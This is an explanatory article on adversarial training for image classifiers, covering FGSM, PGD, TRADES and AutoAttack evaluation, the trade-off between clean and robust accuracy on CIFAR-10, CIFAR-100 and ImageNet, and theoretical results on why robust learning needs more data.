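# Extra data and data augmentation in adversarial training, and their effect on clean and robust accuracy

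## What adversarial training does and how it is scored

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. During training, an algorithm searches for small changes to each input that push the classifier towards a wrong answer, and the classifier learns from the changed inputs. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. The resulting models withstand attacks that leave an ordinary model with almost no correct answers, but they usually make more mistakes on unaltered images. Researchers have tried to recover that lost accuracy by adding real or synthetic training images and by altering the images they already have in various ways.

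### The min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The perturbation budget, ε, limits the size of the change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the most common way to measure it, no pixel value may change by more than ε. If pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps, or about 3% of the range. The ℓ2 norm instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker can alter a few pixels a lot if the rest barely change.

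Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses:

min over θ of E { max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) }

θ stands for the model's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for the perturbation. L is the loss, normally cross-entropy, which grows as the model gives the correct class a lower probability, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most while the weights are fixed. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss under these worst-case perturbations. Ordinary training uses the same expression without the inner maximum.

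Adversarial training alternates between attacking images and updating the network's weights. For each batch, the training program perturbs the images with the weights frozen, then updates the weights on the perturbed images. It has to generate new adversarial examples each time because an example misclassified under the old weights may be classified correctly under the new ones. Danskin's theorem justifies the weight update when the loss function is smooth and the attack finds exactly the perturbation that maximizes the loss. Neither condition holds for neural networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case loss still fell steadily during training.

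### One step and many steps

The cheapest attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes in which direction each pixel value would have to move to raise the loss, and moves all of them that way by the full budget:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

A classifier with three inputs shows the arithmetic of FGSM. Its score is w·x + b, with weights w = (3, −2, 1) and bias b = 0, and it predicts class +1 when the score is positive. The input x = (0.5, 0.6, 0.1) belongs to class +1 and scores 1.5 − 1.2 + 0.1 = 0.4, so the classifier gets it right. The logistic loss for this class is log(1 + exp(−score)), which rises as the score falls, so its gradient with respect to x has the opposite signs to the weights, (−1, +1, −1). With ε = 0.1, FGSM produces x′ = (0.4,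 0.7, 0.0), which scores 1.2 − 1.4 + 0 = −0.2. The classifier now gets it wrong, and the loss has risen from 0.51 to 0.80.

Adversarial training then updates the weights on x′ rather than on x. One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.5 changes the weights to (3.110, −1.808, 1.000) and the bias to 0.275. The original input now scores about 0.85. The worst change within the budget lowers that to about 0.25, so the input is still classified correctly.

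For a linear model like this one, FGSM is exact, meaning no other change within the budget does more harm. The attack shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. That sum grows with the number of inputs, and Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the weakness of neural networks to many tiny changes adding up in this way. A colour image of 32×32 pixels has 3,072 values, so at ε = 8/255 the attack can shift a linear score by about 96 times the average absolute weight. In their test, a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% under FGSM with a large budget of 0.25.

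A deep network is not linear, and the gradient at the original image may mislead after a short distance. FGSM's purpose is speed, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out, and taking several smaller steps finds better adversarial examples. The standard version is projected gradient descent (PGD). It usually starts from a random point within the budget and repeats

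x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y)) )

where α is a step size smaller than ε and Π is the projection, which pulls any pixel that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge. Each step costs a forward and a backward pass through the network, and this is why adversarial training is slow, typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

The extra steps matter for training as well as testing. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at a large budget, the network overfitted to the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and had no robustness against PGD. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they trained with seven PGD steps of 2/255 each, within a budget of 8/255. They also found that a small network trained against PGD can end up assigning every image to the same class, and that larger networks did better. This is one reason robustness research uses such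 large models for small images.

### TRADES and its dial

Mądry's objective puts all its weight on perturbed images. A second widely used objective, TRADES, keeps the two aims apart so that one can set the balance between them. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, began from an identity: the robust error of a classifier (the share of inputs that it gets wrong or that an attacker can make it get wrong) equals its ordinary error plus its boundary error. The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. TRADES has one term for each part:

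L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ within ε of x of KL( f(x), f(x′) )

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the unaltered image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, to penalise the model when its prediction for a nearby x′ differs from its prediction for x. PGD now finds x′ by maximising this divergence. Zhang and colleagues wrote the weight as 1/λ, while later papers such as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) write it as β. The second term contains no label, so it can be computed for unlabelled images, which is useful when adding extra data.

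The weight β in TRADES controls how much ordinary accuracy training gives up for stability. Zhang and colleagues describe an artificial case in which the label flips every ε along a line. A classifier that follows the flips makes no ordinary errors, but an attacker can fool it at every point. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong half the time, but an attacker cannot raise its error rate. TRADES tends towards the first classifier as β goes to zero and towards the second as β grows without limit.

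The tradeoff is less stark on real images. With a modest network on CIFAR-10, β = 0.1 gave 91.31% accuracy on unaltered images and 26.53% under a 20-step PGD attack. At β = 1 the figures were 87.01% and 44.68%, and at β = 5 they were 81.72% and 50.64%. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 thus added 18 points of robust accuracy and lowered ordinary accuracy by about 4, while raising it from 1 to 5 added only 6 and lowered ordinary accuracy by about 5. A single pair of accuracies is therefore weak evidence that a new method is better, because the method may only have shifted the balance between the two, and a fair comparison has to consider both together.

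### Why a weak attack flatters a model

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size, because the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead run an attack and measure the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. This share is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy because the attack may miss perturbations that would cause errors, and a weaker attack gives a looser bound.

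The three-input classifier shows how much a weak attack can overstate robustness. Suppose an attacker moves each of the three inputs up or down by 0.1 at random. Only one of the eight combinations pushes the original score below zero, so the attack would usually fail and the example would be wrongly counted as robust. Weak attacks also overstate the robustness of real models. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. With the same weights and perturbation budget, its robust accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

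PGD can also fail badly. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many of its failures to a fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. When a model gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a model's output scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any classification, so a defence can look strong just because its scores are large.

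Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same algorithm on a loss that divides one difference between output scores by another, so that rescaling the scores has no effect;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and searches at random, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

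An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran the attacks on 49 published models with deterministic outputs. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one model, and by more than 10 points for 13 of them. Mądry's CIFAR-10 model fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, and the TRADES model from 56.43% to 53.08%. Another defence, with a published figure of 31.4%, fell to 0.00%. That result clearly supports using several attacks, because the cross-entropy attack alone had left 89.48% of the images correctly classified.

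*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. Its maintainers run the evaluation themselves and exclude models that have zero gradients, randomise their output or solve an optimisation problem for each input, because such designs often obstruct attacks without making the model more robust. AutoAttack also raises a warning when Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks, a sign that the gradients are misleading. On one flagged model, thirty restarts of Square Attack lowered the score from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack scores are therefore upper bounds as well, though much tighter ones, and robust accuracies from before 2020 are somewhat suspect unless someone has since re-tested the models.

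The RobustBench leaderboard marks every entry that used extra training data, because Croce and colleagues judged that such data give a clear advantage in both clean and robust accuracy. It lists no ordinary models for comparison. *VanillaBench* (2026), which calls RobustBench the most widely used benchmark of its kind, adds ordinary models and measures how much clean accuracy robust models lose relative to them.

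### The datasets and networks

Four image collections carry most of the evidence.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, 32×32 pixels | 10 | ℓ∞ 8/255, or ℓ2 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, 32×32 pixels | 100 | ℓ∞ 8/255, or ℓ2 0.5 |
| SVHN | about 600,000 house-number digits, 32×32 pixels | 10 | set by each paper, often ℓ∞ 8/255 |
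| ImageNet | about 1.28 million training photographs, of varying size | 1,000 | ℓ∞ 4/255 |

The budgets for the CIFAR sets and ImageNet come from RobustBench, which has no leaderboard for SVHN. ImageNet's ℓ∞ budget is half that of the CIFAR sets, so robust accuracies on ImageNet and the CIFAR sets are not comparable. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, so it is a harder test of anything that depends on how much data is available.

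The usual models for the smaller images are wide residual networks. In a residual network, each block of layers adds its output to its input instead of replacing it, which makes deep networks easier to train. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Wide Residual Networks*, found that giving each layer more channels improved accuracy more than stacking more layers. In their notation, a WRN-28-10 has 28 convolutional layers, ten times as wide as those of the original thin design. It has 36.5 million weights, and the number of weights grows with the square of the width. TRADES used a WRN-34-10 for its main CIFAR-10 results, and in 2021 the top two entries on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard were both WRN-70-16 models. Model size itself affects robustness, so a gain from extra data is easiest to interpret when the network stays the same.

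### Three places to change the data

*Adversarial Training*, a 2024 survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, links a shortage of training data to the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. It divides data-side remedies into three kinds, which differ in where they enter the training loop.

Source augmentation enlarges the dataset before training starts. The added images are either collected, often without labels, or produced by a generative model. The training procedure can stay unchanged.

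Generic augmentation happens inside the training loop, before the attack. The program draws an image from the dataset and crops it, blanks out a patch or mixes it with a second image, in which case it mixes the labels too. These changes don't depend on the model's current weights. Almost all adversarial training includes a little generic augmentation. Mądry and colleagues already trained on randomly cropped and flipped CIFAR-10 images, so experiments on generic augmentation mostly test whether stronger changes than crops and flips help.

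The next step is adversarial augmentation, in which the program perturbs the image against the current weights and uses the result to update them. Zhao and colleagues include the choice of attack, its strength, and its starting perturbation in this step, which they call the foundation of adversarial training. The label "augmentation" is slightly misleading, because this step is the inner maximisation of the min-max objective. Adversarial training is possible without extra images or mixing, but removing the attack leaves ordinary training, so experiments on adversarial augmentation compare one attack with another.

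## The clean accuracy that robust models give up

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy even when the network stays the same. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained the same residual network on CIFAR-10 with increasing ℓ∞ budgets. Its clean accuracy was 92.20% after ordinary training, 89.64% at a budget of 2/255, 86.54% at 4/255 and 79.57% at 8/255.

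A robust model can lose clean accuracy for two reasons. The task itself may force the loss, because no classifier can do well on both clean and robust accuracy. Or a classifier that does well on both may exist, but training failed to find it. Extra data and better training methods can recover all of the lost accuracy only in the second case.

### A task that forces the trade-off

Tsipras and colleagues proved that a task can be at fault by constructing one. It has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each input consists of one strong feature and d weak ones:

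- the strong feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise;
- each weak feature is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η = 3/√d.

With d = 10,000, η is 0.03, so a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only about 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 features leaves the mean at 0.03y but shrinks the standard deviation to 0.01, so the mean is three standard deviations from zero, on the correct side. A classifier that predicts the sign of the average is therefore right 99.9% of the time.

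An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η = 6/√d, here 0.06, can subtract 0.06y from every weak feature. This moves their mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the same classifier is then right about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore scores 95% both on clean inputs and under attack.

No way of combining the features avoids this choice, because the attack gives the weak features of a +1 input exactly the distribution they have in an unaltered −1 input. About 5% of unaltered −1 inputs have a misleading positive strong feature and weak features that average below zero. About 95% of +1 inputs look the same after the attack, and a classifier cannot tell the two groups apart. If it relies on the weak features, it gets the 5% right and the 95% wrong, and if it relies on the strong feature,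 it does the reverse.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most (0.95/0.05)δ, or 19δ. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 76% when clean accuracy is 96%, and at most 19% when clean accuracy is 99%.

More training data cannot raise that ceiling. Data helps a learner estimate how inputs and labels are distributed, but the bound applies even to a learner that knows the distribution exactly. Adversarial training also works as intended here. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for a linear classifier and slightly stronger weak features (η of at least 4/√d), minimising the adversarial loss over the whole distribution leads to the classifier that uses only the strong feature. That classifier has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy, which is the right result for anyone who wants robustness.

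The result requires a perturbation budget at least twice the mean of the weak features and a strong feature that sometimes disagrees with the label. If the strong feature always matched the label, a classifier could use it alone and have perfect clean and robust accuracy.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) also objects that the shifted inputs are not adversarial examples under its definition of the term. A typical attacked +1 input has a positive strong feature and an average of −0.03 across its weak features. An unaltered input with those values would belong to class −1 with odds of more than three million to one. The scoring counts −1 as an error only because the input originally came from class +1. On this view, the attacker has moved the input into the other class, and the trade-off results from setting the attack budget too high.

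Photographs contain something like the weak features. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, split CIFAR-10 images into 3,072 principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the images vary along them. Removing the first 512 left about 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network trained on the remainder reached about 85% test accuracy. A network trained on only the last 1,024 components, which hold 0.02% of the variance, still reached about 39%, compared with 10% for guessing. Prach and Lampert concluded that a robust classifier cannot use signals this faint, because a small perturbation can overwrite them.

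The experiment makes a loss of clean accuracy plausible but does not prove that it is unavoidable. It would be unavoidable only if the signals that survive an attack were not enough to identify the class. People recognise most photographs without the faint signals that an attack can change, so the surviving ones are probably enough for most images.

### Whether image classes lie far enough apart

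Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that standard image datasets do not force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They first measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between any two images with different labels in each dataset, then repeated the measurement with randomly assigned labels.

| Dataset | Budget | Smallest distance, training images | Smallest distance, test to training images | Smallest distance, training images with random labels |
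|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet (nine broad classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

The figures for the true labels exclude three images from SVHN and a few from Restricted ImageNet, which were very noisy or duplicates with conflicting labels. In every dataset, the smallest distance is more than twice the budget.

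This distance allows a classifier to be both accurate and robust. If any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can assign each input to the class with the nearest member. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from all others. After an attacker moves it by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the rest, so the classifier still labels it correctly. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the budget.

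The proof depends on the distance between whole classes, including images nobody has collected, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledged this, and their conclusion holds for new images only if the distances measured in the datasets are representative.

The argument also depends on a neural network being able to represent such a classifier. To show that this is possible, Yang and colleagues trained a WRN-40-10 with access to the CIFAR-10 test images. It scored 100.00% on those images when they were clean and 99.99% when they were attacked. This is evidence only of the network's capacity, because a large network can memorise answers it has seen.

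The argument is weakest where it generalizes from the dataset to whole classes. When CIFAR-10 training images are labeled at random, the closest two with different labels are still 0.125 apart, which is four times the allowed perturbation and enough for the proof to hold. Yet no classifier can predict random labels on new images. Yang and colleagues took the larger minimum distance under the true labels as a sign that the real classes are separated, but the average distance to the nearest image with a different label barely changed, from 0.476 with random labels to 0.479 with true ones.

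*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) raises a related objection. A test image may lie far from every other class and also far from the known members of its own, and its distance from known images is then of little use for predicting its label. The paper therefore also requires images of the same class to lie closer to each other than the classes lie to one another.

Yang and colleagues also replied that the constructed task of Tsipras and colleagues differs from the image datasets they measured. Its classes overlap, since a normal distribution has no outer limit, while the image classes do not. But a sample from the constructed task would pass the same distance test. Among 50,000 inputs with d = 10,000, the closest pair from different classes would be roughly 4 apart, about seventy times the budget of 0.06, because at least one of the 10,000 noisy features nearly always differs by that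 much. Points in a space with thousands of dimensions tend to lie far apart whether or not the task forces a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

The proof also assumes that an image keeps its class when an attacker moves it by less than r. Tsipras and colleagues attacked robust CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 0.125, about four times 8/255, and found that the altered images often looked like members of another class. By the distances Yang and colleagues measured, such an image is still at least 0.095 away from every training image of that other class, so an image can change class well before it comes near a real example of the new one. This should happen less often at 8/255, although people misclassify some images attacked at that budget too.

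The distance measurements rule out the simplest reason CIFAR-10 might force a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, which is that nearly identical images have different labels. They don't settle whether the dataset forces a trade-off for some other reason.

### A good classifier may exist and be out of reach

Even if a classifier for photographs can be both accurate and robust, training still has to find it. Prach and Lampert constructed tasks where such a classifier exists but training has no realistic chance of finding it. In the task for a training set of 50,000 examples, each input has 22 large features, each either +1 or −1, and one tiny feature. A rule assigns a class to each of the 4.2 million combinations of large features, and the sign of the tiny feature gives the same class. A classifier can reach 100% clean accuracy by reading only the tiny feature. A classifier that applies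 the rule to the large features and ignores the tiny one would score 100% both on clean inputs and under attack.

A learning algorithm isn't given the rule, though, and 50,000 examples cover at most 1.2% of the combinations. Once the attacker sets the tiny feature to zero, the algorithm can do no better than chance on combinations outside the training set. Averaged over all possible rules, every learning algorithm's robust accuracy is below 51%.

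Computation can also be an obstacle. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes learning problems in which enough examples would identify a robust classifier in principle, but no statistical-query algorithm can find it efficiently. Statistical-query algorithms learn from averages over the data rather than individual examples, roughly as gradient-based training does. Both constructions are worst cases, and neither shows how closely real images resemble it.

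In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) proved a more hopeful result for small attack budgets ε, in two-class problems with no limit on the shape of the decision boundary. They showed that the boundary of the best classifier under attack stays close to that of the best classifier on clean data. The distance between the boundaries is at most proportional to ε if the clean boundary is smooth, and to √ε if it has corners.

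The new theorem does not contradict the constructed task of Tsipras and colleagues, because it assumes that the inputs have continuous densities, and that task has a strong feature that only takes the values +1 and −1. The theorem's constants also depend on the data, so it guarantees little loss when ε is small for the task in question but does not establish whether 8/255 is small for CIFAR-10. The earlier theorem covers every classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear classifiers and suggest that flexible ones can do better. The finite-data version of Morris and colleagues' theorem needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of input values, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR image.

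Yang and colleagues' training experiments are better evidence about real networks than their existence proof. Their adversarially trained WRN-40-10 correctly classified 99.84% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 training images but only 83.51% of the test images. An ordinary network of the same design scored 100.00% and 93.81%. Since the robust network fit the clean training images almost as well as the ordinary one, its lower test accuracy was almost entirely due to poorer generalisation.

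They then added dropout, a standard technique against overfitting that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES model (β = 3) from 91.85% to 94.10% and its accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack from 54.37% to 62.41%. On CIFAR-10, the same change raised clean accuracy from 85.55% to 86.43% and accuracy under attack from 46.63% to 49.01%.

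The data and the task were the same with and without dropout, so a gain in both clean and robust accuracy means that the training had caused part of the loss of clean accuracy. This evidence is limited because each figure comes from a single run, and because dropout in plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.4. Even with dropout, the TRADES model's clean accuracy was more than 7 points below that of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The remaining gap could come from the task, a shortage of data or other faults in the training.

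Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training on small subsets of MNIST gave higher clean accuracy than ordinary training, and that it gave lower clean accuracy only as they added more images. This seems to be evidence against a shortage of data as the whole cause of the loss, because one might expect such a loss to shrink as the training set grows. However, an ordinary model also improves with more data, and it may improve faster over the range they tested.

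### What published models lose

Single experiments like these cover a few networks each. *VanillaBench*, from July 2026, covers 186 RobustBench models published between 2018 and 2024. It compares their clean accuracy with several ordinary references because each answers a different question:

- the best model, the median model and the median of the ten best on a public accuracy leaderboard, with and without entries that used extra data;
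- the best ordinary model up to the year in which the robust model appeared;
- an ordinary model with the same architecture or, failing that, a similar one.

The comparison by architecture comes closest to measuring how much adversarial training itself lowers clean accuracy. Each gap in the table below is the robust model's clean accuracy minus the reference accuracy, in percentage points. The last two columns use leaderboard entries listed as having no extra training data.

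| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Mean gap, same or similar architecture | Mean gap, same architecture only | Ten most robust models: mean gap to the median ordinary model | Ten most robust models: mean gap to the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | −7.59 | −7.92 (41 models) | −5.05 | −5.85 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | −3.50 | −4.04 (9 models) | −4.90 | −5.70 |
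| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | −17.47 | −13.96 (10 models) | −15.13 | −21.21 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −8.52 | −8.52 (30 models) | −4.56 | −13.06 |

On average, robust models have lower clean accuracy than standard models of the same architecture, by about 8 points on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in the ℓ∞ setting, about 4 in the ℓ2 setting and about 14 on CIFAR-100. Among the 41 directly matched CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ setting, the loss ranges from 2.18 to 15.76 points.

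The column for similar architectures is less reliable because it uses proxies. For 94 of the 184 matched models, nobody had published the exact architecture's accuracy with ordinary training, so *VanillaBench* substitutes a related architecture. It pairs the WRN-70-16 with the much smaller WRN-40-8, which reaches 95.34% on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training. The WRN-28-10, also much smaller than the WRN-70-16, reaches 96.0%. An ordinarily trained WRN-70-16 would probably be more accurate than the WRN-40-8, in which case the proxy understates the clean accuracy that the robust model gives up.

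The proxy appears to be wrong on CIFAR-100. The most robust CIFAR-100 model, a WRN-70-16, has a clean accuracy of 75.13% and a listed gap of −20.21 points, which implies a reference accuracy of 95.34%. That is the WRN-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10. Measured against the WRN-28-10's CIFAR-100 accuracy of 80.75%, the gap would be −5.6 points. The mean gap of −13.96 points from direct matches is therefore safer to use, although it is based on only ten models.

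Direct matches are also imperfect, because the ordinary accuracies come from published papers and model collections with varying training recipes. The ImageNet references use an older recipe with lower accuracy than its successor, which may explain why one robust ImageNet model scored 0.39 points higher than its ordinary counterpart. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 (ℓ∞) and CIFAR-100 models also used extra training data, which raises their clean accuracy and hides some of the accuracy lost to robust training.

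The gap to the best ordinary model reflects even more differences besides adversarial training. On ImageNet, that model is CoCa, which has 91.0% accuracy and was pre-trained on billions of images. The best score is still 91.0% among entries listed as using no extra data, so that filter evidently doesn't work well. The gap to the median ordinary model better shows how the ten most robust models compare with a typical one.

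Those ten also have a mean clean accuracy of 93.65% on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.49% for all 98 robust models evaluated against ℓ∞ attacks. Researchers have raised both accuracies together, which one fixed trade-off would not allow, so the task cannot have forced the whole loss that earlier models showed. The remaining loss is largest on CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10. A shortage of data would produce that pattern, but so might the greater difficulty of telling 100 classes apart.

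## Why robust learning needs more examples

The larger loss on CIFAR-100 would make sense if a robust classifier needed more training examples than an ordinary one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that a robust classifier can need more examples even in a very simple task. They compared the task's sample complexity, the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy, with and without an attacker.

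### Two overlapping clouds of points

The task has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each input is a list of d numbers. Inputs in class +1 have mean θ and those in class −1 have mean −θ, with independent normal noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The learner isn't given θ. The Euclidean length of θ is √d, as it would be if every coordinate were 1 or −1.

A simple learner averages the n examples it has, after multiplying each by its label so that they all point towards θ:

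w = (1/n) · (y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ)

It then predicts +1 for a new input x when w·x is positive. Schmidt and colleagues proved three things about this task:

- If σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4), a single example is enough for 99% clean accuracy, with high probability.
- Under a similar limit on σ, the averaging classifier reaches 99% robust accuracy against an ℓ∞ budget ε once n is at least a constant times ε²√d. This holds for ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. For smaller budgets one example is enough.
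- If σ is a constant times d^(1/4) and n is below another constant times ε²√d / log d, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is practically a coin flip.

The upper and lower bounds differ only by constants and a factor of log d. For a fixed perturbation size, the robust classifier needs roughly √d times as many examples as the ordinary one, so increasing the input dimension d 100-fold raises the number needed about tenfold.

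With unlimited data, w would equal θ in this task, and for large d that classifier has almost perfect clean and robust accuracy, so the whole shortfall in robust accuracy comes from having too few examples. In the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, a learner has to choose between clean and robust accuracy even with unlimited data.

### How an attacker gains from small errors

Suppose every coordinate of θ is 1. The averaged classifier has coordinates wᵢ = 1 + eᵢ, where the error eᵢ has standard deviation σ/√n. A new input of class +1 has coordinates xᵢ = 1 + uᵢ, where uᵢ is fresh noise. The input's score is the sum of the products (1 + eᵢ)(1 + uᵢ).

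The ones contribute d to this sum. The errors in w affect it mostly through the products eᵢuᵢ. These are negative as often as positive, so they largely cancel, leaving a remainder of about σ²√(d/n). Since d grows faster than √d, even a very inaccurate w classifies clean inputs well when d is large enough.

An attacker prevents the errors from cancelling, because moving each coordinate by ε in whichever direction lowers the score reduces it by ε|wᵢ|, regardless of the error's sign. When the errors are much larger than 1, |wᵢ| averages about 0.8σ/√n, so the attack lowers the score by about 0.8εdσ/√n in total. This reduction grows in proportion to d, as does the useful part of the score. To still classify correctly, the classifier needs the reduction to stay below d, which requires n to exceed about 0.64ε²σ². If σ grows as d^(1/4), this bound grows as ε²√d, as in the theorem.

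With d = 10,000, σ = 5, ε = 0.25 and one training example, each wᵢ is a normal draw with mean 1 and standard deviation 5. The coordinates of w sum to about 10,000, and its Euclidean length is about √(10,000 × (1 + 25)) = 510. The score of a new +1 input therefore has a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 5 × 510 = 2,550. Zero is 3.92 standard deviations below the mean, which gives a clean accuracy of 99.996%.

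The average of |wᵢ| is 4.07, so the attack lowers the score by 0.25 × 10,000 × 4.07, or about 10,170. The mean score falls to about −170, and the classifier is right about 47% of the time. This figure depends on which example the learner got, and usually lies between 40% and 55%.

With four examples, the standard deviation of the errors falls to 2.5 and the average of |wᵢ| falls to 2.15. The attack now lowers the mean score by about 5,380, to 4,620. The length of w is 269, so the score's standard deviation is 1,346, which puts the mean 3.43 standard deviations above zero.

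| Examples | Standard deviation of the score | Loss to the attack, out of 10,000 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,550 | 10,170 | 99.996% | about 47% |
| 2 | 1,837 | 7,330 | over 99.999% | about 93% |
| 4 | 1,346 | 5,380 | over 99.999% | 99.97% |
| Unlimited | 500 | 2,500 | over 99.999% | over 99.999% |

Clean accuracy would have given the learner no reason to collect a second example.

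The theorem's constants are much looser than this calculation. Schmidt and colleagues' upper bound is 64ε²√d, which gives 400 examples here, and they proved it only for σ up to d^(1/4)/32, or about 0.31. Their lower bound rules out nothing at this size, so some other learner might be robust after one example. If σ stays at half of d^(1/4), as here, the bound rules out robust learning from one example only once d reaches about three million, roughly a thousand times the size of a CIFAR image. The theorem is good evidence of how the need for data grows with input size, but one can't use it to calculate how many images CIFAR-10 should have.

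### Why every algorithm faces the same limit

To prove the lower bound, Schmidt and colleagues draw each coordinate of θ at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the learner starts with no specific knowledge of θ. After n examples, the best estimate of θ is their average shrunk towards zero by the factor n/(n + σ²). If the examples are few and noisy, every coordinate of that estimate is small.

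Once the largest coordinate of the estimate is below ε, the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from every +1 input and add it to every −1 input. Given the training examples, both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, so any classifier is wrong half the time on average. The log d factor arises because the largest of d random coordinates must be below ε, and that largest value grows roughly as √(2 log d).

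The attacker doesn't need to know which algorithm the learner used, because one perturbation per class defeats every algorithm. Similarly, adversarial examples made against one neural network often fool another.

Schmidt and colleagues pointed out that real images could escape the limit if their noise is smaller than the theorem assumes or if the learner has useful prior knowledge. In the worked case, a learner given the fact that all coordinates of θ are equal could classify inputs by their sum and reach almost perfect robust accuracy from one example. Convolutional networks have some such knowledge built in because they apply the same filters everywhere in an image, but it is hard to say how much this reduces their need for data.

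### Data for which one example is enough

Schmidt and colleagues' second task, which they called the Bernoulli model, shows that the need for extra examples depends on the distribution of the data. Every coordinate of an input is either +1 or −1, and it matches the same coordinate of its class's template (θ for one class, −θ for the other) with probability ½ + τ. Here too, one example is enough for 99% clean accuracy, provided that τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4).

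With d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, a coordinate matches its template 60% of the time. If the learner uses a single example as its weights, the score of a new input has a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of about 98, so clean accuracy is again almost perfect. All the weights have size 1, so an attack with budget ε lowers the score by 10,000ε, and a budget of 0.04 removes the whole 400. If the learner knew θ exactly, the mean score would be 2,000, and the same attack would leave 1,600. Schmidt and colleagues proved that all linear classifiers have this problem. They also proved that, at the budgets linear classifiers can withstand, they need on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor.

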